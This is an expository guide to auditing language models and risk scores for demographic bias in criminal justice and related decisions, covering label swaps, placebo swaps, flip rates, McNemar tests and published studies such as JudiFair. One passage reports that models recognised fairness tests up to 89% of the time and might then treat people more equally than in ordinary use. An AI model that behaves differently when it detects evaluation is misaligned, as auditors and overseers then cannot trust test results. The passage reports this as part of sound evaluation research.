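A police report may mention a suspect's ethnicity in the narrative, in a witness statement and as an abbreviation on the form. If the auditor changes only one of these, the report becomes inconsistent.

Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, faced this problem in California, where prosecutors must make their initial charging decision from a report with names, skin colour and mentions of race removed. They built software to remove this information and tested it on police reports from across the United States. The table shows how often each kind of information appeared in 1,067 original reports, which were chosen because they were likely to include it.

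| Information in the report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| A person's name | 97.8% |
| A location | 97.8% |
| An explicit mention of race or ethnicity | 25.5% |
| A physical description, such as skin colour | 23.1% |

Searching for a list of words would not be enough, because "Black" may describe a person or a car, and "Will" may be a name or a verb. An early version of the software missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman, as well as foreign-language passages that could reveal ethnicity. Walia and colleagues found these mistakes by having a second language model look for missed passages and checking a sample of its answers by hand. An auditor preparing a label swap can use the same procedure, but must replace each passage instead of deleting it.

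A label swap usually leaves subtler proxies for a protected attribute in place, such as word choice. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examines German résumés written by language models and finds that gender remained easy to predict after names and gendered wording were removed. In one model's résumés, ordinary words such as "Sport" helped reveal gender. Ethnicity was much harder to predict.

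### What each cue carries

The auditor then chooses a cue, the words that tell the model which group the person belongs to. Every cue also conveys something else.

| Cue | Example | What else it may convey |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | "The defendant is Black" | That someone considered ethnicity worth recording |
| Name | Jamal Washington | Class, age, religion or place of birth |
| Dialect | "He done left" | Region, education and formality |
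| Dress | "She was wearing a hijab" | Sex, religious observance, and a description police can use |
| Neighbourhood | A home address | Income, local crime and intensity of policing |
| Nationality | "He is a French citizen" | Immigration status, language and ties abroad |

An explicit ethnicity label changes the least about a case, but real files often contain names and addresses without stating ethnicity. More realistic cues tend to introduce more differences besides ethnicity.

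#### Names

Names are popular labels because they fit naturally into almost any file. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their test, which included Greg Walsh, Tamika Jackson and Jose Rodriguez. The volunteers recognised the intended ethnic group every time and the intended gender in 97% of ratings.

The raters also judged the Black-sounding names to be lower-status in 56% of ratings and the white-sounding names in none. They took people with Hispanic-sounding names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings and people with other names in none. The Black-sounding names were less familiar to them, scoring 3.01 out of 5 compared with 3.95 for the other two groups. Ten volunteers recruited by the researchers cannot represent the public, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

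Language models differed widely in the class they assigned to names. One classified 93% of the Black-sounding names as lower-status, while Qwen classified none that way. The same pair of names could therefore test the effects of both ethnicity and class in one model, but mainly ethnicity in another. If the first model gave Jamal Washington a longer sentence than Greg Walsh, the auditor could not tell whether ethnicity or class was responsible.

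*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) also found that Hispanic names made language models more likely to attribute poverty when labelling texts. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to choose names that were popular and that they associated with women, older people and white people. A carelessly chosen pair of names might therefore differ in apparent age as well as ethnicity.

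*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model may link a surname with an elite university without favouring applicants with that surname. An auditor can ask a model what a name suggests, but must still swap the name to learn whether it affects the decision.

Auditors can reduce these problems but not eliminate them. They can use several names for each group, so that no single unusual name determines the result. Morla and colleagues used five names for each combination of ethnicity and gender, and repeated surnames within each ethnic group so that men and women differed mainly in first name. Auditors can also state the defendant's job and income in both versions, so that the name adds less information about class. Separating ethnicity from class more fully would require names that people rate as equal in status, which Morla and colleagues did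 not have.

#### Dialect, dress and neighbourhood

Changing a speaker's dialect changes the words of the file, which is risky in criminal cases because those words may be evidence. In African American English, "he be at the shop" means that he is usually there, while "he at the shop" means that he is there now. An auditor who confused the two could weaken an alibi while trying to change only the speaker's apparent ethnicity. A native speaker of the dialect should check every translation.

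Clothing meant to signal one religion can suggest another. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used turbans, hijabs and kufi caps as signs that someone was Muslim. Many men who wear turbans are Sikh, so a model might react to a religion the researchers didn't mean to test. Clothing also helps officers find a suspect, which could be a legitimate reason for a dispatcher to respond differently.

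Neighbourhood is a weak cue for ethnicity because changing an address changes so much else. A new address might move the offence to another police force or court, or rule out a claim to have walked home in ten minutes. Neighbourhood is more useful when the auditor wants to know about its own effect, for example whether a model recommends longer sentences for people from poor areas.

#### How strongly a cue works

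A model can respond to a cue without identifying the group, or miss the cue. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave models requests for medical, legal and salary advice with various signs that the user was Black. They then asked the models whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. The table shows how often two models answered "Black". The ranges cover three lists of names.

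| Cue that the user is Black | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversations | Under 2% | Under 2% |

Language models recognised the intended group every time in Morla and colleagues' test, but they were given only a full name. Tonneau and colleagues attached only a first name to a longer request, which is probably closer to a name at the top of a long case file. When an audit finds no difference between names, the model may be treating the groups alike or may not have registered the name.

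Weak cues can also make models look more alike or more different than they are. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, added passages about community work and interests to otherwise identical résumés. All nine models they tested identified the person's background every time when the cues were most explicit. With the weakest cues, the success rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

A third model in the study by Tonneau and colleagues, OLMo 2, never identified a user as Black from dialect. Yet its advice varied more with dialect than the other two models' advice did. It may have been responding to the grammar or the simpler sentences rather than to an inference about who was writing.

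The choice of cue can reverse an audit's conclusion. Tonneau and colleagues compared answers for Black and white users in nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured white users, by margins too large to attribute to chance. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of racial bias 32% of the time. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), most models showed less bias with culturally distinctive names than with explicit labels.

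None of these tests used criminal files, so the figures may not carry over to sentencing. The findings are still a good reason to use more than one cue and report the results for each cue separately, because an average could hide two real effects in opposite directions.

### One label or two

An auditor can compare a labelled file with an unlabelled one, or compare two files with different labels. Suppose two models read the same burglary case in three versions and recommend these sentences, in months:

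| Version of the file | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No ethnicity stated | 14 | 14 |
| "The defendant is white" | 14 | 16 |
| "The defendant is Black" | 16 | 16 |

The Black defendant's sentence differs from the unlabelled defendant's by two months in both models. It differs from the white defendant's by two months in Model A and not at all in Model B. Model B gives a longer sentence when the file mentions any ethnicity, which is a fault, but it does not treat the Black defendant worse than the white one.

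To test a claim that a system treats Black people worse than white people, an auditor needs two labelled files, one labelled Black and one labelled white. Comparing the file labelled Black with an unlabelled one shows what would happen to the Black defendant's sentence if the label were removed. This comparison is useful when an agency is deciding whether to remove a label, as California did for charging decisions, or to add one.

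A model may still assign a race to an unlabelled file. When Tonneau and colleagues gave no cue about race, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 classified almost every user as white, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". For the first two models, comparing a Black user with an unlabelled one may therefore come close to comparing a Black user with a white one.

The dispatch study uses both designs. Guey and colleagues tested race by comparing calls about "a Black man" with calls that gave no racial description, but tested gender by comparing calls about a man with calls about a woman. The sizes of their race and gender effects are therefore not directly comparable. Adding a third version of the race calls, about "a white man", would have made the designs match.

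### One burglary file, four swaps

Here is an invented file for a model that recommends sentences:

> The defendant is a 24-year-old man who has pleaded guilty to burglary. On a Tuesday afternoon he forced the back door of an empty house and took a laptop and £300 in cash. A neighbour saw a man in a grey jacket climb over the fence. The defendant has one previous conviction, for theft. He works part-time in a warehouse and lives with his mother.

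To test the effect of ethnicity, the auditor adds "He is white" to one copy of the case file and "He is Black" to the other. The swap is clean because nothing else in the file refers to the defendant's ethnicity, both versions are believable, and ethnicity gives a court no lawful reason to change the sentence.

The comparison would no longer isolate race if the neighbour had seen "a white man in a grey jacket" and the auditor overlooked that phrase. The Black defendant's file would then contain a witness who apparently saw someone else. A model might recommend a shorter sentence because the evidence looked weaker, and this could conceal a bias against Black defendants.

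**Religion.** The auditor adds "He is Christian" or "He is Muslim" to the file above. This works, but if the file also included a letter from a vicar praising the defendant's help at Sunday school, the letter would be implausible in the Muslim version. A model might discount it as a mistake or a forgery and recommend a longer sentence for that reason.

The auditor could change the vicar to an imam and the Sunday school to a mosque class, but the model might respond to those details instead of the label. The auditor could instead write in both versions that "a religious leader praised his work with children", which is consistent but vaguer than a real letter.

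When Hu and colleagues changed the place, date or time of a crime, they told the model to rely on the new statement if the rest of the file contradicted it. This leaves the contradiction in the text, and the instruction draws attention to the fact being tested. Rewriting the conflicting passage is safer where possible.

In a test for nationality bias, the two versions are "He is a British citizen" and "He is a Canadian citizen". Both are plausible, but changing the nationality may also change a legally relevant fact. Suppose that under local law a foreigner without permanent residence faces deportation after any sentence of a year or more. A model might recommend fourteen months for the British defendant but eleven for the Canadian, to avoid deportation. The three-month difference would then reflect immigration status rather than a preference for Canadians.

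To fix the swap, the auditor could state in both files that the defendant has a permanent right to live in the country and that the sentence cannot affect that right. The result would then apply only to foreigners with secure status, not to those on temporary visas.

**Wealth.** JudiFair compares a defendant who has no savings with one who has a million yuan. A similar contrast would not suit this burglary, because a man with £1 million in the bank who works part-time in a warehouse and steals £300 is so unusual that a model might infer a hidden motive. "He has no savings" and "He has savings of £5,000" would be more believable, although the smaller contrast may produce a smaller effect.

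Wealth can also be legally relevant, because a court may consider what a defendant can afford to pay. A model might give the richer man a fine and a shorter prison term. The auditor can prevent this by stating in both versions that the court has already decided on prison without a fine, so the model only has to set the length.

Human reviewers, ideally including a lawyer and someone who handles such files at work, should read every pair before the test begins. They should see one version at a time, without knowing which attribute the auditor is testing, and point out anything odd. If they find one version much odder than the other, the auditor should rewrite or drop the pair.

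### Freezing the prompt

The prompt is all the instructions the model receives with the file. The auditor can adjust it during a pilot, but should choose the final prompt, the model version and the main comparison before the main test. Otherwise an auditor could keep changing the wording until a difference appeared or disappeared. Hu and colleagues ran 420 trial queries before settling on their prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main comparison before collecting any answers.

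A fixed prompt can still include planned variation. Guey and colleagues used ten pairs of opening and closing phrases, such as a caller asking whether anyone could hear them. Both versions of a call always received the same pair, so the phrases could not account for the difference between the versions.

The instructions given to a model also limit what the result covers. Aljohani and colleagues told their models to ignore ethnicity, language, insurance and housing when judging urgency. The models failed to follow this instruction if their answers still changed, but unchanged answers might have been due to the instruction, and a hospital that left it out could get different results. An audit of a system already in use should therefore use the instructions its operators give it.

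### The same test on a scoring formula

An auditor can usually test a risk score without rewriting a story, because its inputs are columns in a table. The auditor changes the value in one column and recalculates the score. Suppose a formula gives two points for each previous arrest, three points to anyone under 25 and one point to any foreigner, and flags people who score 8 or more. A 24-year-old citizen with two arrests scores 7 and is not flagged. If the auditor changes his nationality to "foreign", he scores 8 and is flagged.

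Here the auditor can work out the effect for everyone without running the test repeatedly. Being foreign always adds one point, but this changes whether someone is flagged only for citizens who score exactly 7 and foreigners who score exactly 8. If those two groups make up 60 of the 1,000 people in the file, swapping nationality changes the result for 6% of people.

PATTERN has separate scales for men and women. Changing a prisoner's sex means rescoring the whole record with different weights and cut-offs, so the effect varies from person to person.

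If the attribute is not an input, as with ethnicity in the Public Safety Assessment, swapping the label can only confirm what the published list of inputs already shows. The test is more useful when the formula is secret but the auditor is allowed to run it, because a change in the score proves that the recorded attribute affects it.

In some systems, a language model reads the case and fills in a form, and fixed rules then turn the form into a decision. Basu and Chakraborty tested this arrangement by altering names, credentials or phrasing. For seven of nine models, decisions changed less often than when the model decided directly. With GPT-5.2, the share of changed decisions rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model filled in the form inconsistently. Changing an entry on the completed form would miss this problem, so the auditor has to swap the label in the original text.

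## Measuring whether a changed label changes the decision

After running both versions of every case, an auditor can summarise the paired decisions in two ways. The flip rate is the share of cases in which swapping the label changes the decision. The signed shift is the average change, counting direction, so opposite changes cancel out.

Suppose a model chooses between prison and a community sentence in n cases. For each case, let B be 1 if the model chooses prison for the version that describes the defendant as Black and 0 otherwise, and let W be the same for the white version.

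flip rate = (number of cases in which B ≠ W) / n

signed shift = (sum of B − W over all cases) / n

The table shows invented results for 200 cases.

| | White version: prison | White version: community | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black version: prison | 70 | 14 | 84 |
| Black version: community | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 76 | 124 | 200 |

Changing the label from white to Black makes the decision harsher in 14 cases and more lenient in 6. The flip rate is (14 + 6)/200, or 10%, and the signed shift is (14 − 6)/200, or 4 percentage points. The model sends 42% of the Black defendants to prison and 38% of the white ones.

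If 10 of the 20 changes had gone in each direction, the flip rate would still be 10% but the signed shift would be zero. The model would not be harsher to either group on average, but a defendant sent to prison because of a trivial change in the file would still have good reason to complain.

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) found a similar pattern in decisions about consumer complaints. Priest had language models rewrite 1,000 complaints to American financial regulators in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Three AI systems then decided whether each complaint deserved money. They said yes slightly more often for styles associated with older, better-educated and higher-status people, but no gap between groups exceeded half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions 2.6% to 6.3%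 of the time, depending on the system. Some rewrites had changed a fact by mistake, but in a smaller check the disagreements persisted after Priest removed the rewrites that reviewing models had flagged.

Opposite effects in different types of offence can also cancel out, so an auditor who suspects them should plan to calculate the signed shift separately for each type.

When the decision is a sentence in months, the signed shift is the average difference in months. The flip rate is less useful here because it counts a one-month change the same as a five-year change. For example, a model that added one month to every Black defendant's sentence would have a flip rate of 100%.

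### Testing whether chance could explain the shift

If ethnicity made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go in either direction. The exact McNemar test relies on this assumption and ignores the 180 cases that did not flip. Twenty fair coin tosses would split 14 to 6, or more unevenly, about 12% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.12 and the shift is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

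This result is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the signed shift runs from about −0.4 to 8.4 points, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a large one. With twice as many cases and the same proportions, the split would be 28 to 12 and the p-value about 0.02.

Larger audits can give much stronger evidence for a shift of this size. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used McNemar's test on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. In 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants, with a p-value below one in a million.

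### Regression and clustering by case

Regression is useful when the decision is a number, or when the auditor has several labels or repeated runs. The simplest version is:

sentence = a(case) + b × Black + error

The variable Black is 1 for the Black version of a case and 0 for the white version. The term a(case) is a fixed effect, which gives each case its own starting level. For example, a theft might get 3 months in both versions, a burglary 14 months in the white version and 15 in the Black version, and a robbery 40 and 42. The fixed effects absorb the large differences between the crimes. The coefficient b is the average difference between the two versions of each case (0, 1 and 2 months), which is one month.

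Hu and colleagues used this method for JudiFair, with a fixed effect for each judgment. They used the logarithm of sentence length so that a few very long sentences would not dominate the result. On that scale, a coefficient of 0.05 means a sentence roughly 5% longer.

Repeated answers to one case are not independent evidence about other cases. For example, an auditor might run both versions of 10 cases 100 times each. In seven cases the Black version always gets one month more, and in three it always gets one month less, for an average of 0.4 months more. Treating all 1,000 pairs as independent would give a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.46 months. But the auditor has only 10 cases, and another 10 might split differently. A 95% interval based on the 10 case averages runs from about −0.3 to 1.1 months. Clustering the errors by case, as Hu and colleagues did, widens the interval because it accounts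 for the repeated answers within each case.

### Placebo swaps

A flip rate of 10% is hard to interpret until the auditor knows how often the model's decision changes for no demographic reason. The auditor can estimate this with a placebo swap, which changes an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the burglar's jacket. If the placebo swap flips 16 of the 200 cases (8%), the label swap flipped only four more. If the two sets of flips are unrelated, the 95% interval for the 2-point difference runs from about −4 to 8 points.

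In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) compared gender swaps with neutral rewording on 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender altered the model's answer 14.9% of the time, and rewording one sentence without changing its meaning altered it 14.1% of the time. The 14.9% figure on its own is therefore not strong evidence of gender bias.

The placebo should change about as much text as the label swap. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of reworded text from 5% to 60%, one model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on a question about whether patients could look after themselves at home. A heavily reworded placebo could therefore hide the effect of a one-word label, and a very small one could make the model look biased when the cue is long.

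Yang and colleagues then reran two published tests, MedPerturb and DiscrimEval, on Llama models, using as a baseline paraphrases that matched the length of each edit. MedPerturb had reported that gender and writing style influenced medical advice. In the rerun, only 5 of its 120 comparisons significantly exceeded the baseline, and all five involved more colourful language rather than gender. DiscrimEval, published by Tamkin and colleagues in 2023, covers high-stakes decisions about people. None of its 14 comparisons by gender, race or age exceeded the baseline after correction for multiple testing.

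These results do not prove that gender and ethnicity have no effect on the models' outputs. Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning of the text, which would raise the baseline and make a real effect harder to detect. The medical comparison also used only 100 patient descriptions.

Placebos are especially useful when an auditor compares a labelled file with an unlabelled one, because adding any sentence might make decisions harsher. Adding "He is right-handed" would test for this. The auditor should calculate the placebo's signed shift as well as its flip rate.

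### Repeated runs

Language models can give different answers to the same text because they choose words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 invented patient cases through a model ten times each without changing anything. Two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time, averaged over six decisions. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The model had no criteria for the drug decision, so vague instructions may have caused some of the disagreement.

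Across six models, the average rate of repeat disagreement ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither model size nor manufacturer explained the differences. An auditor therefore has to measure this rate on the system being audited, separately for each decision.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model less likely to give different answers to the same prompt, but may not prevent it. Three of the four models run on the researchers' own computer became fully consistent, but a model run through an outside company's service still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. If a court runs its system at a higher temperature, an audit at zero also doesn't test the system as the court uses it. The same is true of an audit that takes the majority answer from five runs, which cut disagreement by 39% in one model, unless the court would do so too.

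For a decision with two possible outcomes, Bellibatlu and colleagues show how random variation and a real effect combine:

expected flip rate = average disagreement between identical runs + (difference in probability)²

If a model recommends prison in 30% of runs for the white version of a case and 40% for the Black version, two runs of the white version differ 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. Two runs of the Black version differ 48% of the time, so the average across both versions is 45%. Comparing one run of each version gives a flip rate of 46%, only one point above that average, even though the signed shift in the rate of prison recommendations is 10 points.

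A flip rate close to the level of random variation is therefore weak evidence of fairness, and the signed shift is a better measure of small effects. For example, Yang and colleagues asked a model whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. In a regression on the model's internal probabilities, however, making the person a woman reduced the odds of "professor" by about two-fifths, which was rarely enough to change the answer.

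An auditor who wants to know how a label affects a particular defendant has to run each version of that case many times. One run of each version can be enough to find the average direction of the effect across many cases, because random flips in opposite directions tend to cancel. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a language model judged which of two closely matched AI systems had given the better answer. Rerunning the comparison changed 21.2% of individual outcomes but moved the overall score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

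### Testing many labels

An audit that tests as many labels as JudiFair does will produce false alarms. If an auditor tests 40 label values at the 5% level and none has any effect, two will still appear significant on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 40 label values, each test needs a p-value below 0.05/40 = 0.00125. With 20 flips, a split of 15 to 5 is significant in a single test, but the corrected test requires at least 18 to 2. The correction reduces false alarms but misses some real effects.

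The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor reports as significant. The auditor sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00125, the second with 0.0025, the third with 0.00375 and so on. The largest p-value below its threshold is significant, as are all the smaller ones. Hu and colleagues also checked whether the total number of significant labels exceeded what chance would produce. This test can detect bias somewhere in the set without identifying the label responsible.

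Auditors who check their results repeatedly and stop when one looks significant also create false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues tested their models in stages, doubling the number of inputs each time, and required much stronger evidence at the early stages.

### When an audit finds no effect

A non-significant result may mean there is no effect or that the test was too weak to find one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes confusing the two as a persistent error in the life and natural sciences.

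An auditor can check a test's sensitivity by planting a disparity of known size in the results. For example, they could take the model's 200 pairs of decisions, change 10 of the Black defendants' community sentences to prison and repeat the analysis. If the analysis does not detect the extra 5 percentage points, it could also have missed a real shift of that size.

Planting a disparity in the answers tests the statistics, but not whether the model's answers depend on the facts in the file. To test that, the auditor can change a fact that ought to matter, for example by raising the burglar's previous convictions from one to ten. Priest did this with consumer complaints, adding a documented bank error in one version and making the problem the customer's fault in another. The difference between these versions was at least 49 times as large as the same system's largest gap between writing styles.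 The systems were therefore responding to the content of the complaints, so the small style gaps were not a sign of general insensitivity.

Equivalence testing lets an auditor conclude that any effect is smaller than a stated size. In the usual procedure, which Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, the researcher first decides on the smallest effect that would matter in each direction. Two tests, one for each direction, then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. Both tests are significant at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the chosen limits.

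Suppose the limit is a signed shift of 2 points in either direction. In the audit of 200 cases, the 90% interval runs from about 0.4 to 7.6 points, so the model does not pass. In an audit of 2,000 cases with 105 harsher decisions and 95 more lenient ones, the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.7 points. The auditor can report that the label does not shift the imprisonment rate by more than 2 points on average. The flip rate is still 10%, so this result does not show whether individual decisions are stable.

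Before seeing the results, the auditor must set the largest shift that will count as negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes an equivalence test, which uses a limit set in advance, from a bound calculated afterwards, which can rule out larger effects but cannot establish that smaller ones are negligible. Choosing the limit is partly a moral judgement. If a court system sentences 10,000 Black defendants a year, raising their imprisonment rate by 2 percentage points would send 200 more of them to prison.

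### Effects of the test's own design

Two 2026 studies examined how the design of bias tests affects their results. Neither tested criminal justice decisions, so these effects could be larger or smaller in sentencing or bail.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether a result from Martin Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026) also applied to hiring, lending and medical triage. Lukk found that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked for a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people.

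None of the 36 planned comparisons by ethnicity or gender was significant after correction. In hiring, equivalence tests ruled out effects as large as those Lukk reported. For the hiring rankings, this required extra data, which the researchers disclosed they had collected after seeing their first results. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of the size Lukk found.

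The researchers also planted disparities in the triage rankings to see how well they could recover them.

| Planted disparity | Recovered estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected planted disparities of 0.25 or more, but Lukk's ranking penalty was only 0.067 places. The equivalence tests are therefore stronger evidence against that penalty in hiring than the planted disparities are.

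Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. In standardised units, this effect was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that list position mattered more than demographics.

In the transparent version of the ranking test, the four candidates had identical profiles but names that suggested different ethnicities. When the researchers later asked the models what the request was for, the models identified a fairness test every time when given multiple-choice options and 89% of the time when answering in their own words. A model that detects a test might treat people more equally than in ordinary use.

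The models also ranked all four candidates equally in every transparent test. They did the same when the profiles differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that the models were hiding a preference. The instructions allowed ties, and the candidates were equally qualified.

To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the four candidates different qualifications. Over many rankings, each ethnic group had each level of qualification and each place in the list equally often, so these differences did not favour any group. Only 2% of the models' descriptions in their own words now mentioned fairness or bias. The figure was 70% with the multiple-choice question, but it was 74% for placebo rankings that involved no ethnic comparison. The list of answers had evidently prompted the models to choose fairness testing, so the open question was the better measure.

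The researchers also caught a mistake in one of their checks. After they reworded the instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants, but the schedule had put Black-sounding names on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording was only −0.01. An auditor who tests a subset of cases should confirm that every label still appears on the same files.

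Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, examined the order of a model's answer options. They tested twelve models, including several that return a choice and its probability instead of text. One question described a neighbourhood with a rich part and a poor part, then asked which group used drugs. The options were "poor people", "rich people" and "can't answer", and "can't answer" was correct because the description gave no evidence about drugs.

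Swapping the first two options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model and the topic. The highest figure came from a small general-purpose model, while a model designed to ignore order never changed its choice. Rerunning the questions in a different sequence changed 0.52% of decisions overall, so random variation could not explain the larger figures.

A model can also look unbiased on average when it gives nearly the same answer regardless of order. Mozo Quesada and colleagues showed models two sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical. One model answered yes almost every time, so it identified the stereotypical sentence in nearly every pair when that sentence came first and in almost none when it came second. Its average across the two orders was close to 50%, which would normally suggest no preference. The researchers therefore recommend testing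 both orders and reporting both the average and how often the model's choice changes.

An option to abstain can hide bias as well. One model chose "can't answer" for 99.5% of the ambiguous questions and had bias scores close to zero, although the probabilities it gave to the other answers leaned towards stereotypes. A sentencing or bail model that could refer difficult cases to a judge might hide bias in a similar way, so an auditor should report how often it refers cases for each group.

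An auditor testing a model that chooses between prison, a community sentence and a fine should try several orders of the options, but use the same order for both versions of each pair. Otherwise the white defendant might get a different sentence only because prison came last in that version's list.

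## What label swaps have found in language models

Researchers have run label swaps on several criminal justice decisions, from how urgently police should respond to a call to how long an offender should spend in prison. Their results conflict. The label hardly ever changed the decision in one test but shifted the decisions of most models in another. The same label also made some models harsher and others more lenient.

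### Sentencing in Chinese cases

JudiFair is the largest of these tests. Hu and colleagues inserted statements such as "Defendant is female" into 1,100 Chinese judgments. The 65 labels have 161 possible values, which gives 177,100 versions. Twenty-five labels describe the defendant, the victim or the crime. The other 40 describe the proceedings, including details remote from the case, such as the judge's savings.

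Each model had to act as a judge and return a verdict and a sentence in months. The 16 models date from January 2024 to January 2025 and include Gemini Flash 1.5, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 4 and DeepSeek V3. All but DeepSeek V3 ran at a temperature of zero, and the figures below come from those 15 models unless stated otherwise.

Hu and colleagues use three measures. Inconsistency is how often swapping the label changes the model's sentence. Bias is a shift in one direction, estimated by regression. Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's sentences are further from the real judge's for one group than for another. If the real sentence was 20 months and a model gives a man 16 and a woman 24, the model is biased against women but equally inaccurate for both. A weakness of the third measure is that the real judge sentenced only the original defendant, so nobody knows what sentence the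 judge would have given in the swapped version.

The paper gives the average inconsistency as both over 15% and around 18%, but the results for the individual models have an average of 20.6% and a median of 17%. LFM 40B changed its answer in 59% of cases and DeepSeek R1-32B in 55%, while the other 13 models ranged from 8% to 22%. Excluding LFM 40B lowers the average to 18%, and excluding DeepSeek R1-32B as well lowers it to 15%, so the two published figures may come from different sets of models.

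These figures count changes as small as one month and include random variation, which the main test does not measure separately. They therefore do not show how often the label itself made the difference. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1, inconsistency ranged from 28% to 84%.

The regressions are more informative because they estimate the direction and size of each effect. The next table lists the individual effects that the paper reports as significant at the 10% level. The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so the table also converts them into months for a defendant who would otherwise get three years.

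| Comparison | Models giving shorter sentences | Models giving longer sentences | Largest reduction | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female, not male | 3 | 6 | −0.045 (1.6 months) | +0.108 (4.2 months) |
| Ethnic minority, not Han Chinese | 6 | 2 | −0.140 (4.8 months) | +0.038 (1.4 months) |
| Muslim, not atheist | 1 | 2 | −0.050 (1.8 months) | +0.022 (0.8 months) |
| Registered in another province, not locally | 2 | 2 | −0.021 (0.8 months) | +0.013 (0.5 months) |
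| Foreign, not Chinese | 1 | 5 | −0.059 (2.1 months) | +0.067 (2.6 months) |
| No savings, not a million yuan | 8 | 1 | −0.128 (4.4 months) | +0.080 (3.1 months) |

In Hu and colleagues' detailed results, six of nine models treated women more harshly than men. Gemini Flash 1.5 gave women sentences about 11% longer than men's, while Qwen2.5 72B gave women sentences about 4% shorter. Hu and colleagues nevertheless write that models affected by the defendant's sex generally treated women more leniently, as human judges did in earlier research.

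The JudiFair study also compares the models with Chinese courts, where earlier research found harsher sentences for people with a rural household registration, or *hukou*. But the label in JudiFair separates local people from those registered in another province, who may come from a city, so it cannot test whether the models penalize rural people. Of the label's four significant effects, two are toward longer sentences and two toward shorter ones.

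Wealth had a more consistent effect. Eight of the nine models gave shorter sentences to defendants with no savings, while LFM 7B gave them longer ones. Some of this difference might be defensible, since a thief with a million yuan in savings is less likely to have acted out of need.

In five of the six effects of nationality, foreigners received longer sentences. The label doesn't specify a country, so it could hide harsher treatment of some nationalities and milder treatment of others. The possibility of deportation may also affect the result. The ethnicity label has a similar limit, because "an ethnic minority" could mean any of China's 55 recognised minority groups.

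JudiFair has no deliberate placebo swap, but the time of day comes close to one. Three models gave sentences 1.5% to 2.7% shorter when the crime took place in the afternoon instead of the morning. The effects of household registration and the two increases for Muslim defendants were no larger than that, so they may reflect a general sensitivity to wording. The largest effects of sex, ethnicity and wealth were at least four times the largest time-of-day effect, so wording is a less likely explanation for them.

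LFM 7B gave sentences about 40% shorter when the case file said that the judge had no savings. Real case files do not mention a judge's savings, so the oddness of the statement may have caused the difference.

The paper also lists effects in months, which are changes in the model's error, not in the length of the sentence. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figure for women is 10 months, meaning that its sentences for the female versions were on average 10 months further from the real judge's. The entries for Mistral Small 3 repeat the logarithmic coefficients instead of giving months.

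### Whether the bias is systematic

Hu and colleagues conclude that 14 of the 15 models are systematically biased. For each model, they compared 96 label values with a reference value at the 10% significance level, so chance alone would produce about 10 significant results. Between 12 and 39 of the 65 labels had significant effects, depending on the model, with a median of 26. If the tests were independent, chance would almost never produce as many as 26.

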